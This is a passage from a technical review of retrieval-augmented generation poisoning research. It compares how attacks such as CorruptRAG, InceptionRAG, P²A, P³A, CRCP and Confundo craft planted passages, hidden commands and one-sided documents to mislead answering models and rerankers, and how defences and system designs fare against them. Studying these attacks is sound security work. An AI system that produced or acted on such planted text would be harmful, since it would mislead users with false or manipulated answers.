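CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, plants only one text per target question. Because the model will also see legitimate passages, the planted text is written to discredit them. It opens with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. It then describes the correct answer as an error repeated by many outdated sources and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding, which makes each legitimate passage look like one of those outdated sources.

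One version of CorruptRAG fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as flowing prose so that the false claim also affects answers to related questions. The paper compares both with earlier methods, all limited to one injected text per question. The ranges below cover four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with five passages retrieved per question.

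| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| Hidden command | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

The search returned the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG texts almost equally often (99% and 98% of the time on Natural Questions), so the difference in their success rates comes from how well they persuade the answering model. Success also depended on which model was answering. GPT-4o was the hardest of the four to mislead in nine of the twelve comparisons, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the easiest in eleven.

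CorruptRAG was much less successful when *ToxicRAG*, which also plants one document per question, reran it on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The template version's ASR was 28–58% and the rewritten version's was 55–77%. PoisonedRAG, again limited to one text, fell to 22–46%. The models, retriever and scoring all differed from the original tests, so it is hard to say which caused the drop.

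ToxicRAG's document gives the model a reason to abandon the correct answer. It describes that answer as once accepted, cites fictitious events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the false answer. ToxicRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 61–91%. This equalled or exceeded the best rival's rate in all twelve combinations of data set and model, by up to 11 percentage points.

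That margin is less reliable than it looks. ToxicRAG's ASR on Natural Questions was 88% in the main test but 71% in a separate test with the same model, retriever and stated settings. This 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over any other attack. The paper notes that the question samples may differ between runs.

The indexes were also very small. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only the 115 to 127 passages linked to the target questions, then added 100 planted documents, so close to half of the index was poisoned. The MS MARCO test is more informative because its index held 9,139 legitimate passages. There, the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, and the ASR was 61–63%. The main obstacle seems to have been getting planted documents retrieved, which was hardly a problem in the smaller indexes.

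### Spreading the falsehood over several texts

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returns to a budget of five texts and to the full collections of millions of passages. Four of the five texts support the false answer, each in a different style and with a different argument. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. PoisonedRAG's five texts all open with the same question and make the same point. On HotpotQA, the average cosine similarity between texts was 0.90 for PoisonedRAG and 0.71 for *Divide and Doubt*.

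This extra work gained nothing in a basic pipeline. Across three open models, the black-box version of the new attack had an ASR of 90–92% on HotpotQA and 85–89% on Natural Questions, while PoisonedRAG had 89–91% and 86–92%. The variety helps against defences that look for clusters of similar passages. The comparison is also the best replication of PoisonedRAG so far, because a different team got similar rates with newer models and a stricter rule that counts a reply as a failure if it also contains the correct answer.

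Chen and colleagues also found that an older retriever, DPR, was less vulnerable to the new attack than the default retriever, whereas Zou and colleagues had seen little difference among the three they tried. With DPR, the search returned 43% of the new attack's planted texts, compared with 86% for the default, and the attack success rate without defences fell from 86% to 62%.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim itself across passages. In its example, the attacker wants the system to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One passage credits Argentina with a different title, and a second says that the same country won both that title and the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage makes the false claim, so the model has to infer it. The reported ASR exceeds 80%. Against a filter that inspects passages one at a time, the ASR on Natural Questions was 72%,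 compared with at most 17% for earlier attacks. The attacker needs more access than in PoisonedRAG, because refining the passages involves sending questions to the answering model and reading its replies.

Larger models were more vulnerable to InceptionRAG, apparently because they are better at combining the passages and following the false chain of reasoning to its conclusion. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern under CorruptRAG, which may be because more capable models are better at noticing that one source contradicts the rest.

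### Thirteen attacks under one set of rules

Each paper picks its own models, questions and scoring, so *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences in a common framework. Seven of the attacks plant a specific false answer. The other six make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when a question contains a chosen trigger word. Several of the researchers also designed CorruptRAG.

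Black-box PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions in the later study, compared with 97% in the original. The retrieval score was 96% in both, so the difference must come from the answering model, the poisoned texts or the scoring. The later study used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues looked for a matching string. Leading models of the time were still vulnerable when the researchers used them to generate the answers.

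The most useful result comes from tests on expanded data sets. Zhang and colleagues added more passages that resemble the question and give the correct answer, then repeated the attacks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the medium-sized expansion.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% → 11% | 81% → 20% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% → 15% | 79% → 20% |
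| Hidden command, white-box | 97% → 14% | 100% → 5% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% → 14% | 100% → 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% → 50% | 99% → 47% |

The paper's summary lists CorruptRAG's template version among the attacks that keep high success rates on the expanded data. On these two collections, however, only the rewritten version of CorruptRAG does so. Both versions' retrieval scores are too high for a test of a single planted document, and imply that each attack could plant about as many texts as the search returned.

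On the expanded Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's texts made up about half of the retrieved passages, yet the ASR was only 11%. When Zou and colleagues planted two or three of the five texts, the ASR was 76–84%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but the most likely explanation is that the remaining passages in the expanded set gave the right answer. Having several good passages on the same point therefore protects a system, but retrieving more text does not guarantee such passages.

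None of the seven defences reliably stopped the attacks. Those that only tried to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks.

### Stance poisoning: true statements, chosen from one side

All the attacks so far depend on a false statement or a hidden command, which a careful reader could in principle find. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed that weakness by planting documents with factually correct arguments for only one side of each of 210 controversial questions.

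An ASR makes no sense here because there is no wrong answer to count. A separate model instead labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the stance score is the average,

$$s = \frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q \in Q'} v(a_q), \qquad v(a_q) \in \{+1, 0, -1\}$$

where $Q'$ is the set of questions that received a usable answer. Refusals are left out, since counting them as 0 would make a system that refuses look balanced. If 55 of 100 answers support a proposal, 25 are neutral and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.35.

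When planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of a topic's documents, the answers of all four tested models, each from a different vendor, shifted towards the planted side. The shift grew steadily with the planted share. A countermeasure that gave the model two supporting passages, two opposing ones and one neutral one, plus an instruction to avoid bias, moved the score closer to zero by as much as 0.35. Where it moved by 0.35, the answers must have been at least that far from balance beforehand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this imbalance may come from the models' own leanings.

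Fact-checking finds no errors in the planted documents because they are accurate and their citations are sound. A filter for odd or off-topic text doesn't flag them either, since they are ordinary documents about the right subject. Only the selection is misleading, and someone can notice that only by looking at the documents on a topic together. The attack takes more material than PoisonedRAG. If a topic has 40 honest documents, an attacker would have to plant about nine more to reach 18.9% of the total. But an interest group that publishes a lot of accurate, one-sided material could have the same effect without breaking into anything, or even intending to influence a chatbot.

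### What the laboratory set-ups have in common

The experiments with false answers share several assumptions, and most of them favour the attacker.

*Guaranteed indexing* helps the attacker most, because it removes the first two of the six conditions for harm. Zou and colleagues defend it by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that argument applies only to systems that take in public pages.

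*Known questions* also raise success rates, though studies disagree about how much. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Hu and colleagues measured much larger drops for older methods. An attacker who knows the subject but not the wording would probably have a success rate somewhere in between.

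Short encyclopedia passages give the attacker two advantages. A planted text of a few dozen words fits into one chunk, so it isn't split, and an encyclopedia may state a given fact in only one or two places. The second advantage may not exist in other collections. A firm that repeats its refund policy in thirty documents resembles the expanded data sets, while the database of a firm with a single page about an obscure product is easier to poison than Wikipedia.

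Without a reranker, a pipeline has one fewer stage at which the planted text could fail. The missing stage may matter less than expected for texts that open with the user's question, since a reranker could also score them as highly relevant.

PoisonedRAG assumes that no one reviews the documents. This favors the attack, because its black-box texts would look strange to anyone who read five of them in a row. Automated filters are easier to evade. A filter for exact duplicates left the attack success rate unchanged because GPT-4 had worded every text differently. A reviewer who approves documents one by one would be little help against stance poisoning.

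Collection size barely affected PoisonedRAG's success. Its ASR on Natural Questions was 97% with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and 95% with 21 million. The similarity measure also made little difference to the black-box version.

The experiments also put the attacker at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers drew their target questions at random and had a model make up the false answers. A real attacker can look for a question that the legitimate documents barely cover, choose a lie that people are ready to believe, and, if the assistant is public, keep asking the question until the poisoned answer appears.

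## Experiments with chunking and reranking: how much of the effect survives

Many production systems split long documents into chunks and rerank the search results, but the basic experiments did neither. Four studies from 2026 added one or both steps. In one of them, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. But in each of the four, at least one attack still succeeded more than half the time.

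### From 88% to 13%

Nie and colleagues tested four attacks on two versions of a system. The simple version passed the search results straight to the answering model. The full version first split the documents into chunks and reranked the results. With GPT-4o answering questions from Natural Questions, the ASRs were:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.2% | 13.3% |
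| The RAG Paradox (another black-box attack) | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG (wording tuned to a retriever and a language model together) | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP (the paper's own attack) | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The pattern was the same with five other answering models and on two other collections, where PoisonedRAG ended at 15–17%.

CRCP takes a passage written by GPT-4o and swaps tokens to improve several scores at once. The text has to resemble the question and score well with a stand-in reranker, and each chunk has to make sense on its own. The method also tries several chunk sizes and penalises text whose similarity to the question changes when the chunk boundaries move.

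The 88.2% attack success rate needs a correction before anyone compares it with other figures, because one reply can count as both accurate and a successful attack. Nie and colleagues count a reply as accurate if it contains the correct answer, and as a successful attack if it matches the attacker's answer. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the simple system's accuracy was 32.6%. The two rates add up to 120.8%, so at least 20.8% of the replies counted as both, perhaps because they mentioned both answers. At most 67.4% gave the attacker's answer without the correct one. The fall to 13% is still large, but it starts from a lower point than the 88.2% in the table.

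There are other reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. According to the paper's text, CRCP's ASR falls most, to 55.8%, when it ignores the reranker, but the paper's table shows a larger drop, to 43.4%, when it ignores coherence. Reducing the reranker's weight to a quarter also lowered ASR more (to 45.3%) than removing it altogether, which is hard to explain. The 92.2% also matches the results for the largest chunks in the study. With the smallest chunks, CRCP's ASR on the same questions was 80–85%, or 70–74% if the system embedded the whole document before splitting it.

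### What splitting does to a planted text

Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together in that comparison, so the drop could come from either. They blame chunking in part, and measure its effect with a signal retention rate (SRR). For a planted document $D$, a question $q$ and a splitting method $\phi$,

$$\mathrm{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c \in \phi(D)} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

where $s$ is the retriever's similarity score and $c$ runs over the document's chunks. If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.56, the SRR is 0.70. That is about the level at which, in these tests, rerankers reliably kept a chunk. With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's median SRR was 0.32, and all of the 100 documents tested were below 0.70. CRCP's median was 0.81, with 7% below.

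PoisonedRAG's SRR of 0.32 is surprisingly low. Its black-box texts open with a copy of the question, typically about 50 characters long, so the first chunk should usually contain all of it. That chunk ought to score about as high as the whole text, or higher, because the split removes the part that is less like the question. The low figure may be due more to how the researchers built or split their documents than to splitting in general.

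The chunks were also small. A 128-character chunk holds about 20 words, and the largest size in the study, 512 characters, is less than a fifth of the 800-token default in OpenAI's file-search tool.

Hu and colleagues used more ordinary settings. They hid each poisoned text inside a longer document, split the documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gave the answering model the top 3. The chance of cutting a text in two is easy to estimate. If a text of $L$ tokens starts at a random point in a long document, and chunks of $C$ tokens follow each other without overlap, then for $L \le C$

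$$P(\text{split}) = \frac{L-1}{C}$$

Hu and colleagues' attack, Confundo, uses texts of at most 40 tokens, so each text has about a 30% chance of being split when documents are divided into 128-token chunks. AuthChain, the strongest older attack they tested, produces texts that average 115 words. That is more than 128 tokens, so a typical AuthChain text doesn't fit into one chunk. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the *Harry Potter* books, the attack success rate was 54% for AuthChain and 88% for Confundo.

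Being short is only part of the explanation. While training the model that writes Confundo's texts, Hu and colleagues cut each draft at a random point and rewarded the model according to the better of the two pieces. The model learned to repeat the false claim in short sentences, so that at least one piece would contain it. Without the part of the training that prepares texts for the pipeline, the ASR fell from 88% to about 60%. The search still returned 91% of the planted texts, so the ASR fell mostly because the texts were less likely to change the answer once found. The SRR doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only similarity to the question.

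Overlap between chunks removes much of the protection that chunking provides. In OpenAI's default set-up, a new 800-token chunk begins every 400 tokens, so any passage of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. That is about 320 words, several times the length of a PoisonedRAG text.

The one drawback of large chunks for the attacker is that a short poisoned text shares its chunk with a lot of other material. This is probably why Confundo's ASR went down slightly as chunks got bigger. But it matters only if the attacker has to hide the text in a longer document. Someone who can submit a support ticket, a forum reply or a one-paragraph page decides how long it is, and a document shorter than one chunk doesn't get split or diluted. Chunking is therefore a weak defence against most routes open to outsiders, and a somewhat better one against a sentence slipped into a long report.

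### A reranker that filters

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang and colleagues added a reranker without any further splitting, which makes the cause of the drop easier to identify. They planted five documents for each of 500 questions per collection, retrieved 100 candidates and let the reranker keep five. The reranker was MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. A cross-encoder reads the question together with one passage and outputs a single relevance score. These are the ASRs on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B:

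| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten (CorruptRAG-AK) | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| P²A (the paper's black-box attack) | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| P³A (the paper's white-box attack) | 82.2% | 72.2% |

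"Plain disinformation" is a false passage written by a language model, with nothing added to help the retriever find it. Without a reranker, it was the least effective attack. With one, it did as well as the rewritten version of CorruptRAG and came within eight points of PoisonedRAG. The reranker removed most of the advantage that older attacks gained by tailoring their texts to the retriever, but it did little to stop ordinary false passages on the right subject.

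This result depends partly on training data that many operators won't have. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reranker on 1,000 further questions from the same kind of data, using the correct passages as good examples and ten irrelevant passages per question as bad ones. None of the examples were poisoned, so a company could do the same with its own documents, but it would need to collect the questions and mark the correct passages.

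The second is a normalisation step, in which the researchers appended the target question to every candidate before reranking. This removes most of the advantage that PoisonedRAG's black-box texts might gain from already containing the question. The paper reports no test without this step, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the reranker itself. An operator who switches on an off-the-shelf reranker has neither the fine-tuning nor the normalisation, and may not see PoisonedRAG's success rate cut in half.

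The two new attacks regain most of the success rate lost to reranking. For P²A, GPT-4o writes a paragraph in the style that rerankers tend to favour, with a direct answer, a confident tone and no digressions. The attacker puts the question in front, as in PoisonedRAG. P³A then changes a few characters in that text to raise its score from the target's own reranker. Its ASR of 72.2% is almost exactly what PoisonedRAG achieved without a reranker. With a single planted document instead of five, P³A still reached 58.6%. Both attacks did worse on MS MARCO, where P²A had an ASR of 40.6% and P³A 53.0%.

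Yang and colleagues also report that P³A transfers well, meaning that texts tuned to one reranker work against another. A comparison with P²A makes this less impressive:

| Collection and target reranker | P³A, tuned to the other reranker | P²A, not tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MiniLM | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| MS MARCO, ELECTRA | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| HotpotQA, MiniLM | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| HotpotQA, ELECTRA | 65.8% | 67.4% |

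Tuning a poisoned passage to the wrong reranker gained the attacker almost nothing. But the passage's prose carries over from one reranker to another, and the attacker can write it without knowing anything about the target.

The character changes affect only about 1% of the text on average, and the paper describes the results as natural and readable. But its published example has about nine changes in one sentence, including digits in the middle of words, which a person reading the document would notice even if the software did not detect them.

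### Product recommendations: frozen and end-to-end tests

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different attacker, a seller who edits a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. The seller doesn't need to plant anything new, because the product is already in the database. Real companies also try to influence AI recommendations.

Earlier researchers tested such edits in what Yin and colleagues call a frozen context. They took a fixed list of products, replaced one description with the edited version and gave the list to the answering model, so the edit couldn't remove the product from the list. In an end-to-end evaluation, researchers put the edited description back into the collection, rebuild the index and run the search again. The product must then make the retriever's top 10, the reranker's top 5 and finally the three recommendations.

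The experiment used Amazon product data and two retrievers, one based on keywords and one on embeddings, with 200 shopping queries for each. The language model Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and answering model. In the tests below, the target product started in tenth place. Only five products go on to the answering model, so the target had essentially no chance of being recommended without an attack. Unlike the false-answer experiments, this one therefore counts hardly any successes that would have happened anyway. The figures are averages over the two retrievers.

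| Edit to the description | Still in the top 10 after the edit | Recommended: frozen list, no reranker | Recommended: frozen list, reranker | Recommended: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to rank the product first | 59% | 11% | 44% | 15% |
| Text in the style of a customer review (CORE-review) | 92% | 30% | 55% | 47% |
| Text in the style of a buying guide (CORE-reason) | 95% | 31% | 50% | 54% |
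| Plea or command refined over several rounds (TAP) | 88% | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Three gradient-based attacks (strings of tokens chosen by computation) | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Across all seven attacks, a fifth of the edited products dropped out of the top 10. The fixed command hurt its own product the most because it added text unrelated to what shoppers were searching for.

The gradient-based attacks hardly ever worked even when the answering model received the edited description directly, so retrieval and reranking could hardly reduce their success further. The table therefore doesn't really support Yin and colleagues' description of these attacks as collapsing before they reach the answering model. The clearest case of an inflated frozen result is TAP, which fell from 78% to 40%.

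The buying-guide text did better end to end than in either frozen test. It repeats the shopper's query several times, so the retriever moves the product up the list before reranking. A test that skips stages can therefore understate a risk as well as overstate it.

In a related test, the team measured the reranker's two effects separately. When the reranker reordered ten products and passed on all of them, the average success rate rose by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top 5 reduced that gain by 4.6 points, so the reranker still helped the attacker overall.

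These results come from one model in one setting. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because it was known to be vulnerable, and they used the same model to tune the attacks that needed a model for tuning. Real shops also rank products by sales and customer ratings, which a seller can't change by editing a description.

### Why the studies disagree about rerankers

The same kind of component cut most attacks sharply in one study and helped several of them in another. The set-ups differed in more than one way:

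| Study | Reranker | What the attacker planted | Passages kept | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuned cross-encoder | False facts, hidden commands | 5 of 100 | Lost 9–83 points with older attacks |
| Hu and colleagues | Standard reranker | False facts | All | Lost 10 points with Confundo, none with AuthChain |
| Yin and colleagues | Prompted language model | Product promotion, commands | 5 of 10 | Gained about 12 points on average |

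The type of reranker matters most for commands. A cross-encoder can only output a score, and it scores a command low because the text doesn't answer the question. A language model used as a reranker reads all the passages in one prompt and writes out their order, so it may treat a command in a passage as part of its own instructions. With the cross-encoder, the hidden command's success rate fell from 67% to 2%, while with the language model, the fixed command's rate in the frozen test rose from 11% to 44%.

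Some language models are easier to manipulate than others. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same team planted commands in passages and asked models to compare passages in pairs, pick the best from a set or sort a list. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, possibly because they are better at following instructions. Flan-T5, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, was much more resistant than the usual chat-style models. A larger reranker may therefore improve search results but also make this attack easier.

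Reranking is less effective against false facts, because a reranker scores passages on whether they answer the question, not on whether the answer is true. It should therefore rank a clear, confident, false answer highly. This is why plain disinformation lost so little of its effect in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and why P²A works.

The number of passages the reranker drops matters just as much. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the reranker reordered the three retrieved chunks but removed none, so the answering model still read the poisoned one. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the reranker removed 95 of 100 candidates. When they retrieved only 40 candidates, P²A's success rate rose from 63% to 76% because fewer unpoisoned passages competed with the poisoned ones.

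Part of the disagreement comes from where the planted text starts. PoisonedRAG's texts are already at the top of the search results, so a reranker can only leave them there or move them down. The products in the shopping tests started at the bottom of a list of ten, so reordering could only leave them there or move them up. Even a reranker that shuffled the results at random would therefore seem to weaken the attack in the first case and help it in the second.

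### Does the failure of old attacks mean that the risk is low?

Hu and colleagues warn that a security team should not conclude its system is fairly safe if the published PoisonedRAG attack achieves an attack success rate (ASR) of 13% against it. Whether they are right depends on how much more an attacker needs to know to achieve a higher rate.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides a way in | Success rate with the added stages |
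|---|---|---|
| P²A | The target question and a language model to write the text | 41–73% |
| P³A | The same, plus the target's own reranker | 53–73% |
| CRCP | The target question, plus a reranker similar to the target's or access to its scores | 92% |
| Confundo | The target question and a small model trained on stand-in components | 88%, or 78% with a reranker |
| CORE-reason | A product that already ranks tenth, the shopper's query and a language model to write the text | 54% |

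P²A is the strongest evidence against the team's conclusion. Its attacker needs nothing that PoisonedRAG's attacker didn't have, and only gives the language model better instructions. Confundo takes more preparation, but its attacker never has to query the target, and the model that writes the texts has only 0.6 billion parameters, so training it takes little compute. The low success rates for older attacks mostly show that their texts were written for a simpler system, so testing with them measures how well a pipeline handles attackers who haven't adapted.

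The added stages do make a difference. The reranker cut P²A's success rate from 92% to 63% on Natural Questions and from 80% to 41% on MS MARCO. CRCP is the only attack that lost almost nothing, and it comes from the study with the least consistent figures. Three of the four studies introduce a new attack, which looks better when older attacks fail, and the researchers chose both the pipeline and the settings for those older attacks. Yin and colleagues, who introduced no attack of their own, found a best end-to-end success rate of 54% for products that started in tenth place and about 70% for products that started in sixth.

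All these attackers know roughly what the user will ask, and losing that knowledge can reduce an attack's success more than a reranker does. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted 40 or 60 PoisonedRAG texts on a topic and then asked 5,000 other questions about it. The search returned at least one planted text for 90.8% of these questions in a database of 10,000 documents, but for only 9.6% in a database of 100,000. Database size matters a great deal for questions the attacker didn't foresee, because a larger database is more likely to hold a legitimate document that matches the question better, though it mattered little when Zou and colleagues asked the exact questions their texts were written for.

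Large databases also compare the query with only some of their entries, a shortcut that most laboratory tests leave out. They often use an index called HNSW, which links each entry to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. The search may never reach a planted text. With a million documents, HNSW lowered the retrieval rate of an earlier topic-wide attack by 17 points, even on questions that the attacker knew.

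Chen and colleagues designed their own attack to address both problems. Some of its texts cover different parts of a topic, and others link them together, so a search that retrieves one is likely to retrieve more. In a database of two million Wikipedia documents, the search returned planted texts for over 72% of questions the attacker had not foreseen, but the assistant promoted the attacker's chosen product or claim in only 31% of cases.

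## Experiments on answering models and defences: what happens after retrieval

In the topic-wide attack by Chen, Wang and Zhang, the search returned the planted text, but the attack still failed for roughly four questions in ten. After retrieval, the outcome depends on how the software presents the passages, which model reads them and whether a defence intervenes.

### One poisoned document in four systems

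Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, kept the answering model fixed and changed the system around it. All four systems used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions and planted one document containing a false claim for each. For all of these questions, the search normally finds a correct passage in its top 10, so the false claim nearly always had to compete with a correct passage.

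The simple pipeline read the top 10 passages once and answered. The agent had the same search as a tool and could reword the query, search again or open a particular document. The debate system gave each of the 10 passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argued over several rounds, and another copy wrote the conclusion. The recursive system collected every passage from every article in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It then wrote code to search and compare them, and called itself on selected parts.

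The main attack used the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated. The table's attack success rate (ASR) covers only questions the system answered correctly without an attack. The last two columns cover all 921 questions under attack and are calculated from Korn's counts of reply types.

| System | Correct without an attack | ASR | Settled on a wrong answer | Listed rival answers or gave none |
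|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline | 92.0% | 81.9% | 73% | 11% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 29% | 19% |
| Recursive system | 91.5% | 24.4% | 29% | 2% |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 45.5% | 2% | 72% |

The recursive system and the agent settled on a wrong answer equally often, even though the recursive system's ASR was much lower. Korn counts an attack as successful if the reply conveys the attacker's answer without giving the correct one, and in practice this includes many replies that list both answers and choose neither. At least 153 of the agent's 423 failures were of this kind. The recursive system did better because it usually gave the right answer where the agent hedged. Under attack, it was correct on about 69% of questions, compared with 51% for the agent and 16% for the simple pipeline.

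The debate system's ASR is even harder to interpret. The system settled on a wrong answer only 14 times in 921, but it also failed to give a clear answer to 41.4% of questions without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original design in its model and in what the copies saw between rounds, so the result is weak evidence about debate in general.

### A plain falsehood, step by step

Korn also planted ordinary false passages of 80–120 words, written in encyclopedia style with nothing added to help the search find them. These resemble an honest mistake or an old page that nobody updated. In the simple pipeline, the search returned the false passage for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

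$$0.615 \times 0.521 = 0.320$$

Korn's overall figure is slightly higher, at 32.8%. The product leaves out questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer although the search had not returned the planted passage. With $S$ for a success and $R$ for retrieval of the passage, the full sum is

$$P(S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(S \mid \text{not } R)$$

Korn recorded 302 successes, about 295 of them with the passage in the model's context. The other seven came from the roughly 355 questions where the passage was not in context, a rate of 2%. Some of these seven may be model errors, and others may come from the 110 questions that Korn kept even though the "false" answer partly overlapped with a correct one.

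The crafted text raised the simple pipeline's attack success rate on all 921 questions from 32.8% to 83.0%. Part of that rise came from better retrieval, since the search returned the crafted text almost every time. To measure the effect of the wording alone, Korn compared the two texts on questions where the search had returned both. The crafted wording accounted for 32 points of the 50-point rise, and for 30 points of the agent's 34-point rise.

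Of the agent's wrong answers, 63% repeated CorruptRAG's stock phrases about outdated sources or the latest data, compared with 34% for the simple pipeline. Korn suggests that repeated searching exposes the model to the attacker's framing more often. The gap may also be due to reply length, because the agent tends to narrate its search and longer replies have more room for such phrases.

### More evidence or better reasoning?

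The simple pipeline processed the poisoned document alongside nine others, while the recursive system processed it among about 2,600. The lower ASR could come from this dilution or from the recursive system's methodical comparison of passages. Korn argues that dilution cannot fully explain the result, because the recursive system had the plain falsehood in its context more often than the simple pipeline did (94.5% against 61.5%) and still resisted it better. This argument is weak because a larger collection is more likely to include the false passage and also contains more passages to dilute it, so dilution alone would predict the same pattern.

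The agent's results are better evidence. When the plain falsehood was retrieved for questions that each system could normally answer, the attack succeeded 14.9% of the time against the agent, 16.1% against the recursive system and 49.3% against the simple pipeline. Resisting a plain falsehood evidently doesn't require thousands of passages, but it may require more than ten, because an agent that searches again can also find more honest passages. In the earlier benchmark of 13 attacks, adding honest passages on the same point weakened even the rewritten CorruptRAG text, with no change in how the system reasoned. Extra evidence could therefore explain a good part of Korn's gains.

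Settling the question would require giving the simple pipeline everything the recursive system read. Korn did not run that test, saying that most of the collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. The answer matters to operators because the systems differ in speed, with median reply times of 6.4 seconds for the simple pipeline, 11 seconds for the agent and 79.5 seconds for the recursive system. Korn's attacker planted only one document and did not tailor it to any of the systems. An attacker who knew that an agent would look for corroboration could plant supporting documents as well.

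### How much the answering model matters

The choice of model can make as much difference as the design around it. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) put five PoisonedRAG texts among ten retrieved passages on HotpotQA. With no defence, the attacker's answer appeared in 30% of replies from GPT-4o and 77% from Llama 2 13B, an older and much weaker model. Korn, citing the 13-attack benchmark, reports that systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted attacks markedly better than others.

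In tests from *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), using a larger model did not by itself help against poisoning. With one PoisonedRAG text per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies from Llama 3 8B and 57 of 100 from Llama 3.1 70B. With five texts, it appeared in 96 and 95. Without an attack, it appeared in 17 replies from the smaller model and 8 from the larger one, so the poison changed more of the larger model's answers.

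Retrieved documents can also mislead a model that knows the right answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed. They asked each model about these cases without documents. When it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document and counted how often it gave up the correct answer. No attacker was involved, but an attacker would also want the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

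| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |

Two features of the test push these rates up. The outdated document was the only one in the context, so nothing contradicted it, and the prompt in the main tests instructed the model to follow the document where it conflicted with prior knowledge. When Ahmed and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate on medical questions fell from 66% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75% to 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Many RAG systems carry a similar instruction because retrieval is meant to override the model's prior knowledge. An operator can check for this risk factor in a minute.

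GPT-5.5 is the newest answering model in any of these experiments, so none of them covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Newer models may weigh sources better, but GPT-5.5's medical result is a reason not to assume that they do.

### How the success rate can fall without better answers

Each reply to a target question gives the correct answer, the attacker's answer, some other wrong answer, or no clear answer. If $C$, $A$, $W$ and $N$ are the shares of these four outcomes, then

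$$C + A + W + N = 1$$

The ASR measures only $A$. A defence that turns the attacker's answers into refusals lowers $A$, raises $N$ by the same amount, and leaves $C$ unchanged.

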